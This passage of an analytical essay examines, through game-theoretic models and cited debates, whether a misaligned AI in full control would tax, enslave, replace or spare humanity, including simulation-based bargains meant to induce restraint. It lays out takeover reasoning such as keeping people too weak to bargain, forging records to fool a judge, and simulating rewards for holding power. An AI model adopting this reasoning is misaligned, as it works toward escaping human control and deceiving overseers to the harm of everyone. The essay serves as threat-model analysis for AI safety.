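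Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects people only if some rival would take less from them, for example because that rival has less use for zinc, and only if the rivals don't collude. In Polborn and Polborn's model, two agents form a coalition to remove a third, which is a reason to worry about collusion. Thompson also lists collusion as one way for humans to lose the option of exit.

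### How patient the AI has to be

When people have nowhere to flee, only the AI has choices to make in the game. In each period it can trade, steal everything or tax. Let S be what it gets by stealing everything once, T what it gets from taxes in each period, and s what it can take in each period after the theft, when people have little reason to produce. (Here s is an income, whereas in the earlier sections it was humanity's small share of all resources.) Thompson assumes that S is larger than T, that T is larger than s, and that trade again brings in the least. Since taxing always brings in more than trading, the AI never trades.

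The choice between taxing and stealing depends on the discount factor δ. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now plus s in every later period, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that taxing is at least as good when

T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs,

which is the same as

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The top of the fraction is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of stealing, and the bottom is how far its income falls after it steals. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stealing 190, while at 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 110.

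Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily. Because it can have backups, it has no natural lifespan and might last for millennia, so it shouldn't care much about one good year.

An AI with a long potential life may still be impatient. If it fears a rival or a shutdown, it has to discount its future for that risk as well, as the one in Saklakov's model did. If its discount factor would otherwise be 0.99, then with the numbers above it does better to steal once the risk of losing its position passes about 21% per period. The discount factor also depends on the length of a period, which here is the time people take to respond to plunder by producing less, and might be a harvest or a year. An AI in a race with another AI might count each day's delay as a loss of 1%, which compounds to a discount factor of about 0.03 over a year. So patience seems a fairly safe assumption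 for an AI that has already won, but much less safe for one that is still competing.

### Goods that do not exist yet

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything from a given group of people, perhaps because several AIs have uncertain claims to them. So it has no long-term stake in their output and no reason to leave them an incentive to work. Thompson takes his solution from the late nineteenth-century caravan trade of west central Africa.

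Leeson (2007) studied that trade in *Trading with Bandits*, using the reports of about 20 European travellers. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, went inland to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. They controlled the supply of firearms and could strike a village and leave before anyone caught them, so plunder should have been the easiest way to get what they wanted. Villages reduced the temptation by keeping few goods in stock, which left little to steal. The villages asked for payment in advance and delivered the goods months or even years later.

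Lending to a village also gave a caravan reason to leave it unharmed and to discourage other caravans from attacking it, because the villagers had to be alive and well to repay the debt. By the end of the century, Angola alone was exporting nearly $4 million a year in goods from producers in the remote interior.

In Thompson's version, humans move first and produce either a large surplus or only enough to live on. If there is a surplus, the AI steals it. If there isn't, the AI can steal what little there is, ignore the humans, or pay them now for zinc that they will make later. Thompson assumes that trading with the humans is worth more to the AI than ignoring them, and that stealing what little they have is worth the least. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor is at least the value of ignoring them divided by the value of trading with them. If trade is worth 20 and ignoring them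 is worth 15, a discount factor of 0.75 is enough. A less patient AI ignores the humans, who keep the little they have.

This result depends heavily on how Thompson ranks the payoffs. For the single AI, he assumed that stealing from people who produce very little brings in more than trade. Here he assumes the reverse, reasoning that the AI could use the energy and attention for something better. That is reasonable for a caravan that has to travel a long way home. But a superintelligence might be able to take what little these people produce with hardly any effort, and then it would.

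Caravans also could not stay to supervise. An AI that could watch people permanently would not need to pay them in advance, because it could tax them or force them to work. The humans in the supposedly bleakest case get the full value of a fair trade, which is better than what the single AI leaves them, because the AI has weak control over them. A decisive strategic advantage would strengthen that control.

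The African credit agreements protected people much less when caravans wanted slaves rather than goods that villagers could produce. Leeson found few mentions of these agreements in the first half of the century, when slaves were the main goods traded. They became common after the abolition of the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and of slavery in 1858. Villagers could leave rubber in the forest until someone had paid for it, but they had no similar way to withhold themselves from slavers. An AI with a use for the matter in human bodies, or for the ground under them, would be more like the slavers than the rubber traders.

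Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can neither impose credible sanctions nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted. If he's right, even an indifferent AI in full control would spare us that outcome as long as it was patient.

### What else the land could produce

Thompson's conclusion depends on a premise, stated in a footnote, that human output remains valuable to the AI. He argues there that even an AI that was better than people at making zinc might leave the job to them, because its computing power would be more valuable in interstellar engineering. This is a good reason to think human labour would be worth something. But people also use land, energy and matter, which the AI could use for its own production if the people were gone.

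Thompson's model leaves this option out, but adding it takes only one more term. Suppose the AI takes everything, clears the people away and then uses their land, energy and matter itself, which brings it an income of R in each later period. That income replaces s, so taxing pays only if

T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δR.

With S at 100, T at 30 and R at 10, the AI still needs a discount factor of at least 0.78. That minimum rises to 0.875 if R is 20, and to nearly 0.99 if R is 29. If R is 50, the right-hand side is an average of 100 and 50, weighted by patience. It can't fall below 50, and taxes bring in only 30, so the humans aren't safe however patient the AI is.

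Patience makes things worse for people once their replacement would produce a larger income, whereas in Thompson's model it protects them because killing them destroys an income. With R at 50, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 gains 90 units by replacing people instead of taxing them. At 0.99 it gains 2,050, so it would replace them even if clearing the land and building new factories used up 2,000 units, or almost 67 periods' worth of taxes.

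Olson's theory already includes a version of this limit. He notes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own subsistence to make guarding him worthwhile. When people produce barely more than they consume, the strong have almost nothing to tax, and their treatment of those people depends on whether they want the territory.

Thompson thinks an AI that needs nothing from humans would have little reason to steal from them. It might still do great damage as a side effect of its work, and he suggests that humanity could perhaps pay it to do less damage. But it isn't clear what humanity would pay with if the AI had no use for anything people could make. Such an AI could also have a reason to steal, because it could still want the land people live on.

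How R would compare with T is an empirical question, and the answer would probably change over time. An AI without its own robots would depend on people to run the power stations, mines and chip factories that sustain it, so it might get nothing by removing them. The encompassing interest would be strong during that period, but it would weaken as the AI built machines to do the same work. T could also rise if the AI gave people better tools, but people need food, air and space that machines don't, so it is hard to see how T would stay above R indefinitely. Human rulers who no longer needed workers could make the same comparison.

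### Hot dogs and horses

Thompson's footnote relies on the law of comparative advantage, a well-known reason economists have for thinking that the weak always have something to sell. The English economist David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example of trade in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 of Freedonia's buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs,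 both get what they want, with Freedonia working 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Trade works here because the two countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time it takes to make one, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Sylvania is slower at making both, but it gives up fewer buns per hot dog, so both countries do better if it makes more of the hot dogs and trades them for buns. As long as those ratios differ, both sides can gain from trade at some price. An AI a million times as productive as we are would be very unlikely to have exactly the same ratios as ours.

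Yudkowsky accepts the law of comparative advantage but denies that it protects anyone's life. The arithmetic assumes that both countries and their workers go on existing, and shows only what each should make. It leaves out whether Freedonia would be better off with Sylvania's land. In the example, Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If annexing Sylvania would save it two hours, a selfish Freedonia would do that instead. Yudkowsky points to the European settlement of the Americas, where the native peoples' labour wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. He applies the same reasoning to the sunlight that falls on Earth.

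The law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. An employer won't pay a worker more than the cheapest alternative. If a machine can do a day of someone's work for ten cents, the most that person can earn is about ten cents a day, and food might cost two dollars. There are still gains from trade at ten cents, but the worker starves. Horses were in this position after the car arrived. They could still pull carts, and a horse was presumably worth employing for some amount of hay, but that amount wasn't always enough to live on, and many horses were slaughtered.

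A human body uses only about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes, and a person might well do something worth more than 100 watts of electricity at today's prices. But keeping people productive benefits the AI only if their work is worth more than what it could otherwise do with the same 100 watts, plus the farmland and machinery needed to turn energy into food. The human body evolved for other purposes, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were the best use of those resources.

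The horse analogy has limits, because people own property, vote and can retrain, and past machines mostly raised wages over the long run. These facts matter a great deal in an ordinary economy, even a highly automated one, but they matter less under an actor that no one can resist, which doesn't have to respect property or count votes. Retraining helps only if there is still some work that people do better than machines could with the resources needed to support those people.

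### Trading with ants

In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of work we would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the outsides of tall buildings, guarding crops against other insects and carrying glue to cracks in pipes. We can't get most of this work by force, because overpowering a colony gets us only dirt and a few crumbs. People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants, but Grace thinks they misunderstand what ants could offer.

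She also estimates a wage. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, so perhaps they would work for $5 a day. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass in a few weeks, removing roughly 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs she would expect on a small cafeteria's floor. Light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour in the United States. Hiring the ants would be much cheaper if we could explain the job and the pay to them, as an AI could to us.

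The strong can't always replace trade with theft, because taking what the weak have often doesn't get the strong the work the weak could do. Grace also points out that the weaker side doesn't need much skill to trade. If we could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house, both sides would gain. Humans could at least offer to stay out of a more powerful actor's way.

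But getting out of the way would save the AI only what it would lose by moving us by force, which would be very little if the gap in power were large enough. We would also need somewhere to go that the AI didn't want, just as ants can move to the garden because we don't want all of it.

Grace argues that people might keep some niche uses for a while, because AIs might become very powerful well before they could do every human job better. She doesn't claim that this usefulness would last. Ants can do things we can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything that humans do, and she grants that we could become less useful to them than ants could be to us.

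Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in reply to her. He argues that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that cows survive in such numbers because we can't yet rearrange their matter into anything more useful to us. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, the number of cows may fall too. On his account, an AI would stop trading with a person once it could turn that person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that didn't need to be paid. This is the condition that R exceeds T, applied to each person separately. The remaining horses survive mostly because some people care about having them around, not because they are profitable.

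Grace and Soares disagree only slightly. Grace thinks useful humans could survive for a time alongside a powerful AI, and Soares describes what happens when they stop being useful. An AI might become powerful long before it can replace people, and a lot could happen in between, but that gives us little reason to call its benevolence stable.

### Life as a tax base

If human work does stay more valuable than anything the AI could replace it with, people would live under what Thompson calls a rational autocrat. It would want them healthy and reasonably calm, and it would take as much from them as it could without reducing what it could take later. In the invented example with the 50% tax, that left people a quarter of what they could have produced in freedom. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher, who makes sure his cattle have water and protection, rather than to a wolf hunting elk.

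How much a ruler takes depends on how much he wants. A ruler whose wants can be satisfied might tax well below the revenue-maximising rate once he had his palace. Olson thinks this rarely happens, because autocrats' main expense comes from their desire for armies, prestige and larger domains, which has no natural limit. He says the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all they could. A scope-sensitive AI, which would always value having more resources, would also take as much as it could.

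Thompson admits that enslavement fits his model just as well as taxation does. A patient slave-owner would provide food, health care and education wherever these increased what it could extract over time, and would avoid torture to the extent that it reduced output. As Thompson argues, this incentive protects against gratuitous cruelty. But it protects people only for what they produce, so it gives the AI no reason to keep alive anyone who will never produce more than they consume, such as many of the very old and the severely ill, or to let the population exceed the most profitable size.

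People do better when those in charge also earn income in the economy they tax. Olson compares an autocrat with a majority that earns a third of the national income in the market. At a tax rate of one third, the last dollar the autocrat collects reduces national income by three dollars and his own tax receipts by one, so he breaks even. The majority would lose the same dollar in tax receipts and another dollar of its own earnings, so it chooses a lower rate. McGuire and Olson showed that a majority with a large enough share of market income takes nothing for itself. This is an argument for giving the governed a share of control, but it doesn't explain why an autocrat would grant one.

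An autocrat might have some reason to keep the weak productive. Thompson suggests that the AI could commit to a limit on what it takes, such as a fixed tax schedule or a hard cap on its share, because people who trust the limit would produce more. Olson sees the same gain but doubts that an autocrat can collect all of it, because no one can force an autocrat to keep its promises.

Making the limit enforceable would also reduce the AI's income. In Thompson's ranking, an AI that humans can punish ends up trading, which brings it less than taxation does. If taxes bring in 30 units per period and trade would bring in 5, the AI would lose up to 25 units in every later period by letting people acquire an effective court, an army or a place to flee. So the same interest that leads it to keep people fed also gives it a reason to keep them too weak to bargain.

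## Is kindness to the weak a stable policy if someone stronger may exist?

The reasons for restraint so far all depend on the weak being able to fight, build a rival or produce something worth taxing. An actor that no longer fears or needs anyone on Earth might still be less capable than something older that arose near another star. If such a being judged newcomers by how they had treated those weaker than themselves, kindness to the weak would work like insurance.

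### A golden rule for unequal parties

The mathematician I. J. Good stated the idea as a rule: treat your inferiors as you would have your superiors treat you. Among equals, self-interest supports the ordinary golden rule fairly well, because the person you help may later help you. Under Good's rule, the recipient can't return the kindness, so someone else has to, and they may never have met the recipient.

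The AI researcher Mark Waser proposed a similar policy for machines, which he called rational universal benevolence. The argument for such a policy is that no AI could be certain of remaining the strongest, so wiping out people who cooperate with it might anger a stronger actor while gaining it almost nothing.

But even a small sacrifice counts against kindness. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 units if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. A player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gets 1 unit less by cooperating than by defecting. An AI that thought it might want humans later could also keep only their genetic data, like the stingy superintelligence described earlier. So the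 case for universal benevolence has to rest on how likely it is that a stronger being exists and cares.

### A chain of civilisations

A simple game shows how the stronger being could give others a reason to be kind. Civilisation B discovers a weaker civilisation A, which can't retaliate. If B is kind, each gets 2 units. If B is selfish, it gets 3 and A gets nothing. This meeting alone gives B no reason to be kind. Later, a stronger civilisation C discovers B and faces the same choice, then an even stronger D discovers C, and so on.

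Every civilisation in the middle of the chain has two such meetings, one as the strong side and one as the weak side. If everyone is selfish, it gets 3 units from the first and nothing from the second. If everyone is kind, it gets 2 from each, or 4 in all. Only the civilisation at the top would do better in the selfish world.

Suppose each civilisation spares a weaker one that has spared those below it, and takes what it likes from any other weaker one. A had nobody below it, so it counts as kind. If C and everyone above it follow this rule, B gets 4 units by sparing A but only 3 by robbing A, because C would then rob B. B does best by following the rule too, as does everyone else in the middle, so the rule is an equilibrium. Universal selfishness is also an equilibrium, because if C will rob B whatever B does, B gets 3 units by robbing A and only 2 by sparing it.

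The kind equilibrium needs more information than the rule suggests. Suppose B has robbed A, and C is deciding whether to punish B by robbing it. If D looks only at how C treated B, D will take C for a robber and rob it. C would then get 3 units by punishing B and 4 by letting it off, so it lets B off. B can foresee this, rob A safely and end up with 5. The threat against B works only if D accepts that robbing a robber is fair, so D must know what B did to A. Judges further up the chain need to know a longer history, much of it about civilisations that may no longer exist.

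It is also unclear why civilisations would settle on the kind equilibrium. Its defenders expect agents to drift towards it because it leaves nearly everyone better off, and because those who adopt the rule early do well once enough others do too. At least one informal simulation, in which players of unequal strength met repeatedly, could kill each other and acquired reputations for aggression, gives this some support. Cooperative strategies generally outlasted aggressive ones.

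Those players could learn from earlier meetings. The philosopher Brian Skyrms explains human cooperation similarly. People live near others who behave as they do and copy whatever seems to succeed, so when a cooperative cluster does well, its neighbours start to imitate it. This requires neighbours who meet often and are similar enough to copy one another. Civilisations separated by thousands of light years would have no such history, and neither would a single AI that had been developed in a data centre and had met only people. People do hold power over farm animals, which are unlike them, and most people eat meat. Few seem to worry about how a stronger species would judge them for it.

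### What the insurance is worth

In the chain game, kindness takes 1 unit from B, and C's mercy is worth 2 units to B. For kindness to benefit B on average, B therefore needs a more than 50% chance that a stronger civilisation will arrive and follow the rule. A dominant AI might need a much smaller chance, because sparing humanity would take only a tiny part of its resources.

Let *j* be the chance that the AI will one day face a stronger judge. Let *k* be how much kindness to humans would raise the chance that this judge spares the AI, and let *w* be what the AI would then keep, as a fraction of everything it could have. If *s* is humanity's small share, sparing humanity pays when

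*j* × *k* × *w* > *s*.

Suppose *s* is a billionth. Suppose also that the AI sees one chance in a million of ever facing a judge, thinks kindness would raise its chance of mercy by one percentage point, and expects to keep half its resources if the judge is merciful. The left side is then five billionths, so the AI's expected gain from kindness is five times what it gives up. Kindness would stop being worthwhile only if the AI put the chance of facing a judge below one in five million.

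Few actors could rule out a stronger being that confidently. The argument also applies to an indifferent AI, since it requires only that the AI want to keep pursuing its goals. It therefore appeals to people who doubt that a misaligned AI would care about us at all.

*k* is a difference between two chances, and it may be zero. A judge might reward ruthless efficiency, or look down on an AI that had wasted a planet. If the AI has no idea what strangers reward, the possible judges who favour cruelty cancel out those who favour kindness, and kindness isn't worth any sacrifice as insurance. Pascal's wager has the same problem. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward was infinite, but there are many possible gods, and they might reward different things.

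The chain of civilisations gives some reason to expect more kind judges than cruel ones. If a civilisation expects to be judged in turn, it benefits from upholding a rule that protects the merciful. A rule of sparing only robbers would be self-defeating, because a judge that spared a robber would have shown mercy and would fail the same test when it was judged. This argument works only if judges follow general rules. A judge with peculiar tastes, or with a use for the newcomer's stars, could ignore them.

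The judge must also be able to find out what happened. Aliens who arrived a billion years after humanity's death would have to reconstruct what happened from records the AI controlled. The AI could forge those records, or revive a few thousand people from stored DNA when it saw the aliens coming. If such deception is easy, *k* is close to zero even if every judge values kindness.

### The last link

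Suppose the chain has five civilisations, A to E, and everyone knows that nobody stronger than E will ever exist. E has no judge, so it robs D however D has treated C. D therefore gains nothing by sparing C, and robs it. C foresees this and robs B, and B robs A for the same reason. So nobody spares the weak, even though only E has no judge.

This happens because everyone knows where the chain ends. If no civilisation is sure that it's the last, each can still expect a stronger one to judge it. When kindness takes only a billionth of its resources, the strongest civilisation may spare the weak even if it thinks such judgement is very unlikely.

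An actor's doubts can shrink with time, however. An AI that spreads through its galaxy, finds it empty and learns how rarely life begins may push its estimate below one in five million. It can change its policy on that day, since humanity will be no harder to remove than before. Kindness of this sort is stable only as long as the AI remains uncertain, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at reducing its uncertainty. (If it went on finding signs of older civilisations, of course, its reason to be kind would grow.)

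Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (reposted in 2017, first published about five years earlier) suggests a way round the problem. An alien AI called 9-tsiak wakes more than two billion years ago and calculates that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe. Any AI even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead. To negotiate its surrender in advance, 9-tsiak builds a model of the oldest AI in its own mind. From this model, 9-tsiak learns that the oldest AI was afraid too. The oldest AI could not know that it was the oldest when it woke, so it made the same calculation and looked for someone to surrender to.

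Each AI can therefore work out a bargain that all of them would accept before learning their rank. Under this bargain, the stronger AI protects the weaker one's values, provided that this isn't too inconvenient. They might average their goals, which Alexander calls a values handshake, or the weaker one might keep its own star system. This is acausal trade, in which two parties reach a deal by predicting each other, without any contact.

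The bargain so far covers only AIs, and humans are not in a position to make one. But the modeled AI in Alexander's story adds a condition that would protect us. It demands that 9-tsiak spare every species that might build an AI, and promises to destroy any AI that hasn't committed to sparing them. It makes this demand because it could never have existed if some earlier AI had wiped out the species that was going to build it. The chance that people might build a rival is therefore the reason to leave them alone in the story, whereas it was a reason to kill them in Powell's model of preventive war.

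Readers of the story found gaps in it. One observed that the bargain doesn't suit a scope-sensitive AI, which would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half. Another pointed out that an AI considering the bargain already exists, whatever it decides. It might do best by making peace with other AIs and conquering every species that hasn't built one yet. The promised punishment is meant to prevent this, but carrying it out would mean fighting an AI that had grown large through conquest, for the benefit of beings that don't exist.

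A third reader thought the terms would depend on what the weaker side could destroy. If it could ruin 99% of the stronger side's star systems, it might get half of everything. If it could destroy only its own, it would get much less, and if it could destroy nothing quickly, it would get nothing. Humans would probably be in this last position.

Alexander returned to these ideas in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), as a speculation about God. He posted it on April Fools' Day and said that an atheist who speculates about God on that date can always claim to be joking.

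### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024) discusses a similar possibility soberly in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft made up mostly of bullet points. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have preferences or agreements that dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or people running a simulation in which we live. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways. For instance, the universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

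The host might have norms, as a club or a group of countries does. These could arise because advanced civilisations come to want similar things, or because each predicts what the others will do and adjusts to it. The host could also influence places it cannot reach. Suppose a newcomer cares about what happens in a distant region that the host controls. The host can treat that region better or worse depending on how it predicts the newcomer will behave at home. A newcomer who understands this has a selfish reason to behave well, even if no visitor ever arrives.

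Bostrom concludes that we have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", meaning one that cooperates and doesn't insist on having its own way. Such an AI might be allowed to use some of its resources for private purposes.

The weak might still not be safe. The host might care about the welfare of beings it doesn't control, but its norms might also give more votes to more powerful civilisations. Bostrom lists this as one of several possible arrangements and doesn't choose among them. He also warns that the host could find an exclusive concern for the human species objectionable. An AI might study the question carefully and decide that the host didn't particularly care whether humans kept their planet.

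The critique *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom's framework needs better support for its assumptions about what would motivate advanced AIs, whether aliens would be rational and want to expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. If they didn't, there might be many powerful beings but no common norms.

Bostrom also notes that some prudential reasons for following the norms may depend on not knowing certain things, which a better-informed civilisation might know. He compares this to choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", where people are fair because they don't know what position they will occupy. Once they find out, the strong have less reason to be fair. For a policy of kindness to last, the actor would have to bind itself to it while still ignorant.

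### A world that might be a test

David Matolcsi builds that into his proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. In this version, the judge doesn't need to travel, because the AI may already be inside a world the judge made.

Suppose humans somewhere build an AI that shares their values and go on to settle much of the universe. They use a small part of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough that an AI that has only just become able to take over its world can't tell them from reality. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does.

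To pass the test, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. Before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real, it must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm people and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If the AI passes, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it attacks people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before rewriting its code, it gets at most a server to run on.

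An AI that takes over a real world faces the same choice, because it can't tell which kind of world it is in. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible, and let *x* be the chance that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing humanity gains it ten planets in a simulation and loses it one planet in the real world, so it does better to spare us when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, which is when *x* is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If it thinks the simulators are only 50% likely to keep their promise, the threshold rises to 1 in 6.

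The proposal deals with several of the earlier difficulties. The simulators see everything, so the AI can't forge the record. The AI binds itself while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation, so it will go on sparing people even after it has conquered a thousand galaxies and decided that no simulator would bother to create so many. The simulators also offer a reward for good behaviour without threatening to destroy anyone, unlike the AI in Alexander's story. Matolcsi thinks threats would be wrong and that a clever AI might refuse to give in to them.

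The reward requires people in a world where humans kept control to give up ten or more planets for each one saved in a world where humans lost it. They could have filled those planets with happy lives, so Matolcsi admits that this is a bad trade for anyone who simply wants as much happiness as possible across all worlds. He would make it anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

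The AI may also lose more than a planet by sparing Earth, because turning the whole Earth into a factory could let it start expanding sooner, and galaxies slip out of reach while it waits. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a year's delay loses about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards us, he estimates that the loss could be as much as one part in a hundred million, ten times the billionth used above. Aliens therefore make it more likely that a judge exists, but they also increase what the AI loses by being kind. Matolcsi answers that the simulators could offer the AI more, and he thinks enough people would give up one part in ten million of everything for this purpose.

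It's less clear that anyone would keep the promise. In the discussion under Matolcsi's essay, one commenter compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever becomes rich, which the adult ignores. People who had survived the arrival of AI would no longer be afraid for their families, and might find better uses for ten planets. Matolcsi shares this worry, which is why he wants to commit now. He replied that rich adults probably would keep a solemn childhood vow to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on toys.

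After taking over, a misaligned AI could counter these simulations by running its own copies of the same moment and rewarding the young AIs that ignored human interests. If humans had only a small chance of winning in the first place, AIs would control far more worlds than humans and could run far more of these copies. Matolcsi responds that the simulations take few resources compared with the rewards. Some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that values planets by number wouldn't, so he expects humans to offer larger rewards than the AI would.

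He also concedes that an AI might not take any of this seriously, and might refuse to give up a real planet for one offered by beings it has never seen. The question was still open in February 2026, when *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* appeared on LessWrong. An AI trained to seek reward might care only about the rewards its developers give it, or it might care about whoever ultimately controls its reward. In the second case, a simulator's incentives could influence the AI more than anyone else's.

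### Agents that reason alike

Another argument for restraint doesn't depend on a meeting or a simulation, only on other agents thinking in a similar way. If you played the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this section against an exact copy of yourself in another room, the copy would do whatever you did, so you would each get 2 units or each get 1. Cooperating seems clearly better. But your choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and a player who considers only what an action causes will reason that defecting gains a unit whatever the copy does. This way of choosing is called causal decision theory. A player who follows evidential decision theory instead considers what each choice is evidence of, and cooperating is excellent evidence that the copy is cooperating too.

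Caspar Oesterheld applies this to the whole universe in what he calls multiverse-wide cooperation. If the universe is large enough, it contains many distant agents with different goals who reason about such problems much as we do. When one of them decides to give some weight to the others' goals, it gains evidence that the others are doing the same for it. Suppose that an AI gives up 1 unit to help strangers' goals, and that similar decisions elsewhere bring its own goal 10 units. The AI gains 9 units overall, although it will never meet the strangers or learn what they did.

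This would solve the problem of forged records, since the other agents need no evidence about Earth in particular. But it doesn't clearly protect the weak, because the agents who take part are those whose reasoning resembles the AI's and who can help it achieve its goals. Powerless humans on Earth can't help it, so they benefit only if enough participants happen to care about creatures like them. That seems possible, since some participants would presumably be civilisations that evolved from living creatures and remember being weak. However, some participants might also want unpleasant things done to us, and the AI would have to weigh their wishes too.

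We also can't assume that a powerful AI would reason this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that a decision theory can be best by its own standard without helping the agents that use it to survive or grow rich. It adds that evolution and markets reward the resources an agent actually gathers. They wouldn't favour an AI for benefits that its goals received in another galaxy.

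### Why would it pay us?

Matolcsi was answering an essay by Nate Soares, who compared humans to horses in the argument about trade. Soares takes this kind of decision theory seriously, but he thinks people who place their hopes in it wrongly assume that its users are friendly and cooperate on principle. In his view, its users cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want.

Soares's test is whether the other side would have acted differently if it had foreseen a betrayal. An agent that applies this test would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, and take its 3 units, because the rock "cooperates" regardless. Soares thinks that humans who build a superintelligence are in much the same position as the rock. They might release an AI because they see a 50% chance that it will later hand over half the universe. But they can't tell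 a faithful AI from a treacherous one, so they would release either, and the treacherous one would end up with twice as much. To make the deal work, they would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to see what it would do in the distant future, and if they could do that, they could probably build a kind AI to begin with.

This seems right about bargains between an AI and the people who made it. Matolcsi doesn't really dispute it, because the bargain he describes is between an AI and other people, in worlds where things went well. Soares granted in the discussion that such people could in principle trade with an AI, but he doubted that they would have enough to offer.

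Part of Soares's doubt depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, on which every chance event splits the world into branches, one for each outcome. A person who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may think that a fifth of the branches succeed. Soares replies that the outcome could already be settled the same way in nearly all of them, and the 20% only reflects our ignorance of which way. Suppose humanity would have succeeded only if 75 separate coin flips had all come out differently. The failed branches would then outweigh the successful ones by 2⁷⁵ (about 40 billion trillion) to 1. The survivors couldn't get the losers a single star, even by trading away all the matter they had.

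Matolcsi thinks the outcome is much less settled than that. Chance events determine who is born, who falls ill and which laws pass, and he sees no reason to count only branches that split off recently. He adds that if the outcome were so firmly fixed, it would be odd for Soares to spend his career trying to change it. Soares agrees that 75 coin-flips would very likely be enough if they began fifty years ago, since they could produce a different set of people. But he thinks those survivors would have far more lost worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours. Matolcsi replies that there would also be more survivors to contribute, so only the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones matters.

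The title of a follow-up post from May 2025 is a question about whether civilisations should randomise, given that one survivor might rescue the others. If they made a truly random choice between two plans for handling AI, some branches would try each plan. Even if one plan was certain to fail, the branches that tried the other might survive and use their resources to rescue the rest. This would reduce the problem Soares describes, if at least one plan could work.

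Soares also objects that humans would be bidding against everyone else who wanted something from the same AI, which is closer to the problem of the unknown judge. An AI in another branch, for example, might offer to make a few paperclips in return for a few staples. The survivors would also have to guess what our particular AI wanted, since misaligned AIs might have many different goals. Matolcsi believes they could find out by simulating how such AIs come into being, and reward each according to the goal it turned out to have. Soares still thinks that if anyone pays for us, it will more likely be kind aliens than our own relatives, and that they might buy copies of our minds instead of our lives on Earth.

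Neither of them expects the bargain to give people much power. Matolcsi asks an AI with open-ended goals only to leave humans alive and free on one planet. The AI would police that planet for rival AIs and keep the rest of the universe. He would reduce the number of planets in its reward in proportion to the number of people it killed during its takeover, but would still give it two if it permanently left some people alive and free.

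Matolcsi would ask for more from an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish some limited task. It would have to create a successor that shared human values, hand over power to that successor and keep only a guarantee of its own safety. The simulators would give such an AI certain survival if it did this, a 50% chance if it only spared people, and at most 25% if it did neither. An AI with satiable preferences would lose little by giving up control, so a modest chance of being in a simulation might persuade it. But Matolcsi recognizes that it could instead conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and reward every copy for holding on to power. He doesn't know which it would choose.

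## Would a misaligned AI in full control leave humans a small share?

Even an indifferent AI might spare people because of what it expects from a distant judge or a simulator. If it expects nothing from either and can replace human workers with something better, it might still mine the asteroids and leave Earth alone, since it has no wish to harm anyone and the universe is very large.

### An agent whose goals leave Earth out

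Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of this situation. They divide the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step, an agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores each region by its final state and tries to maximize the total.

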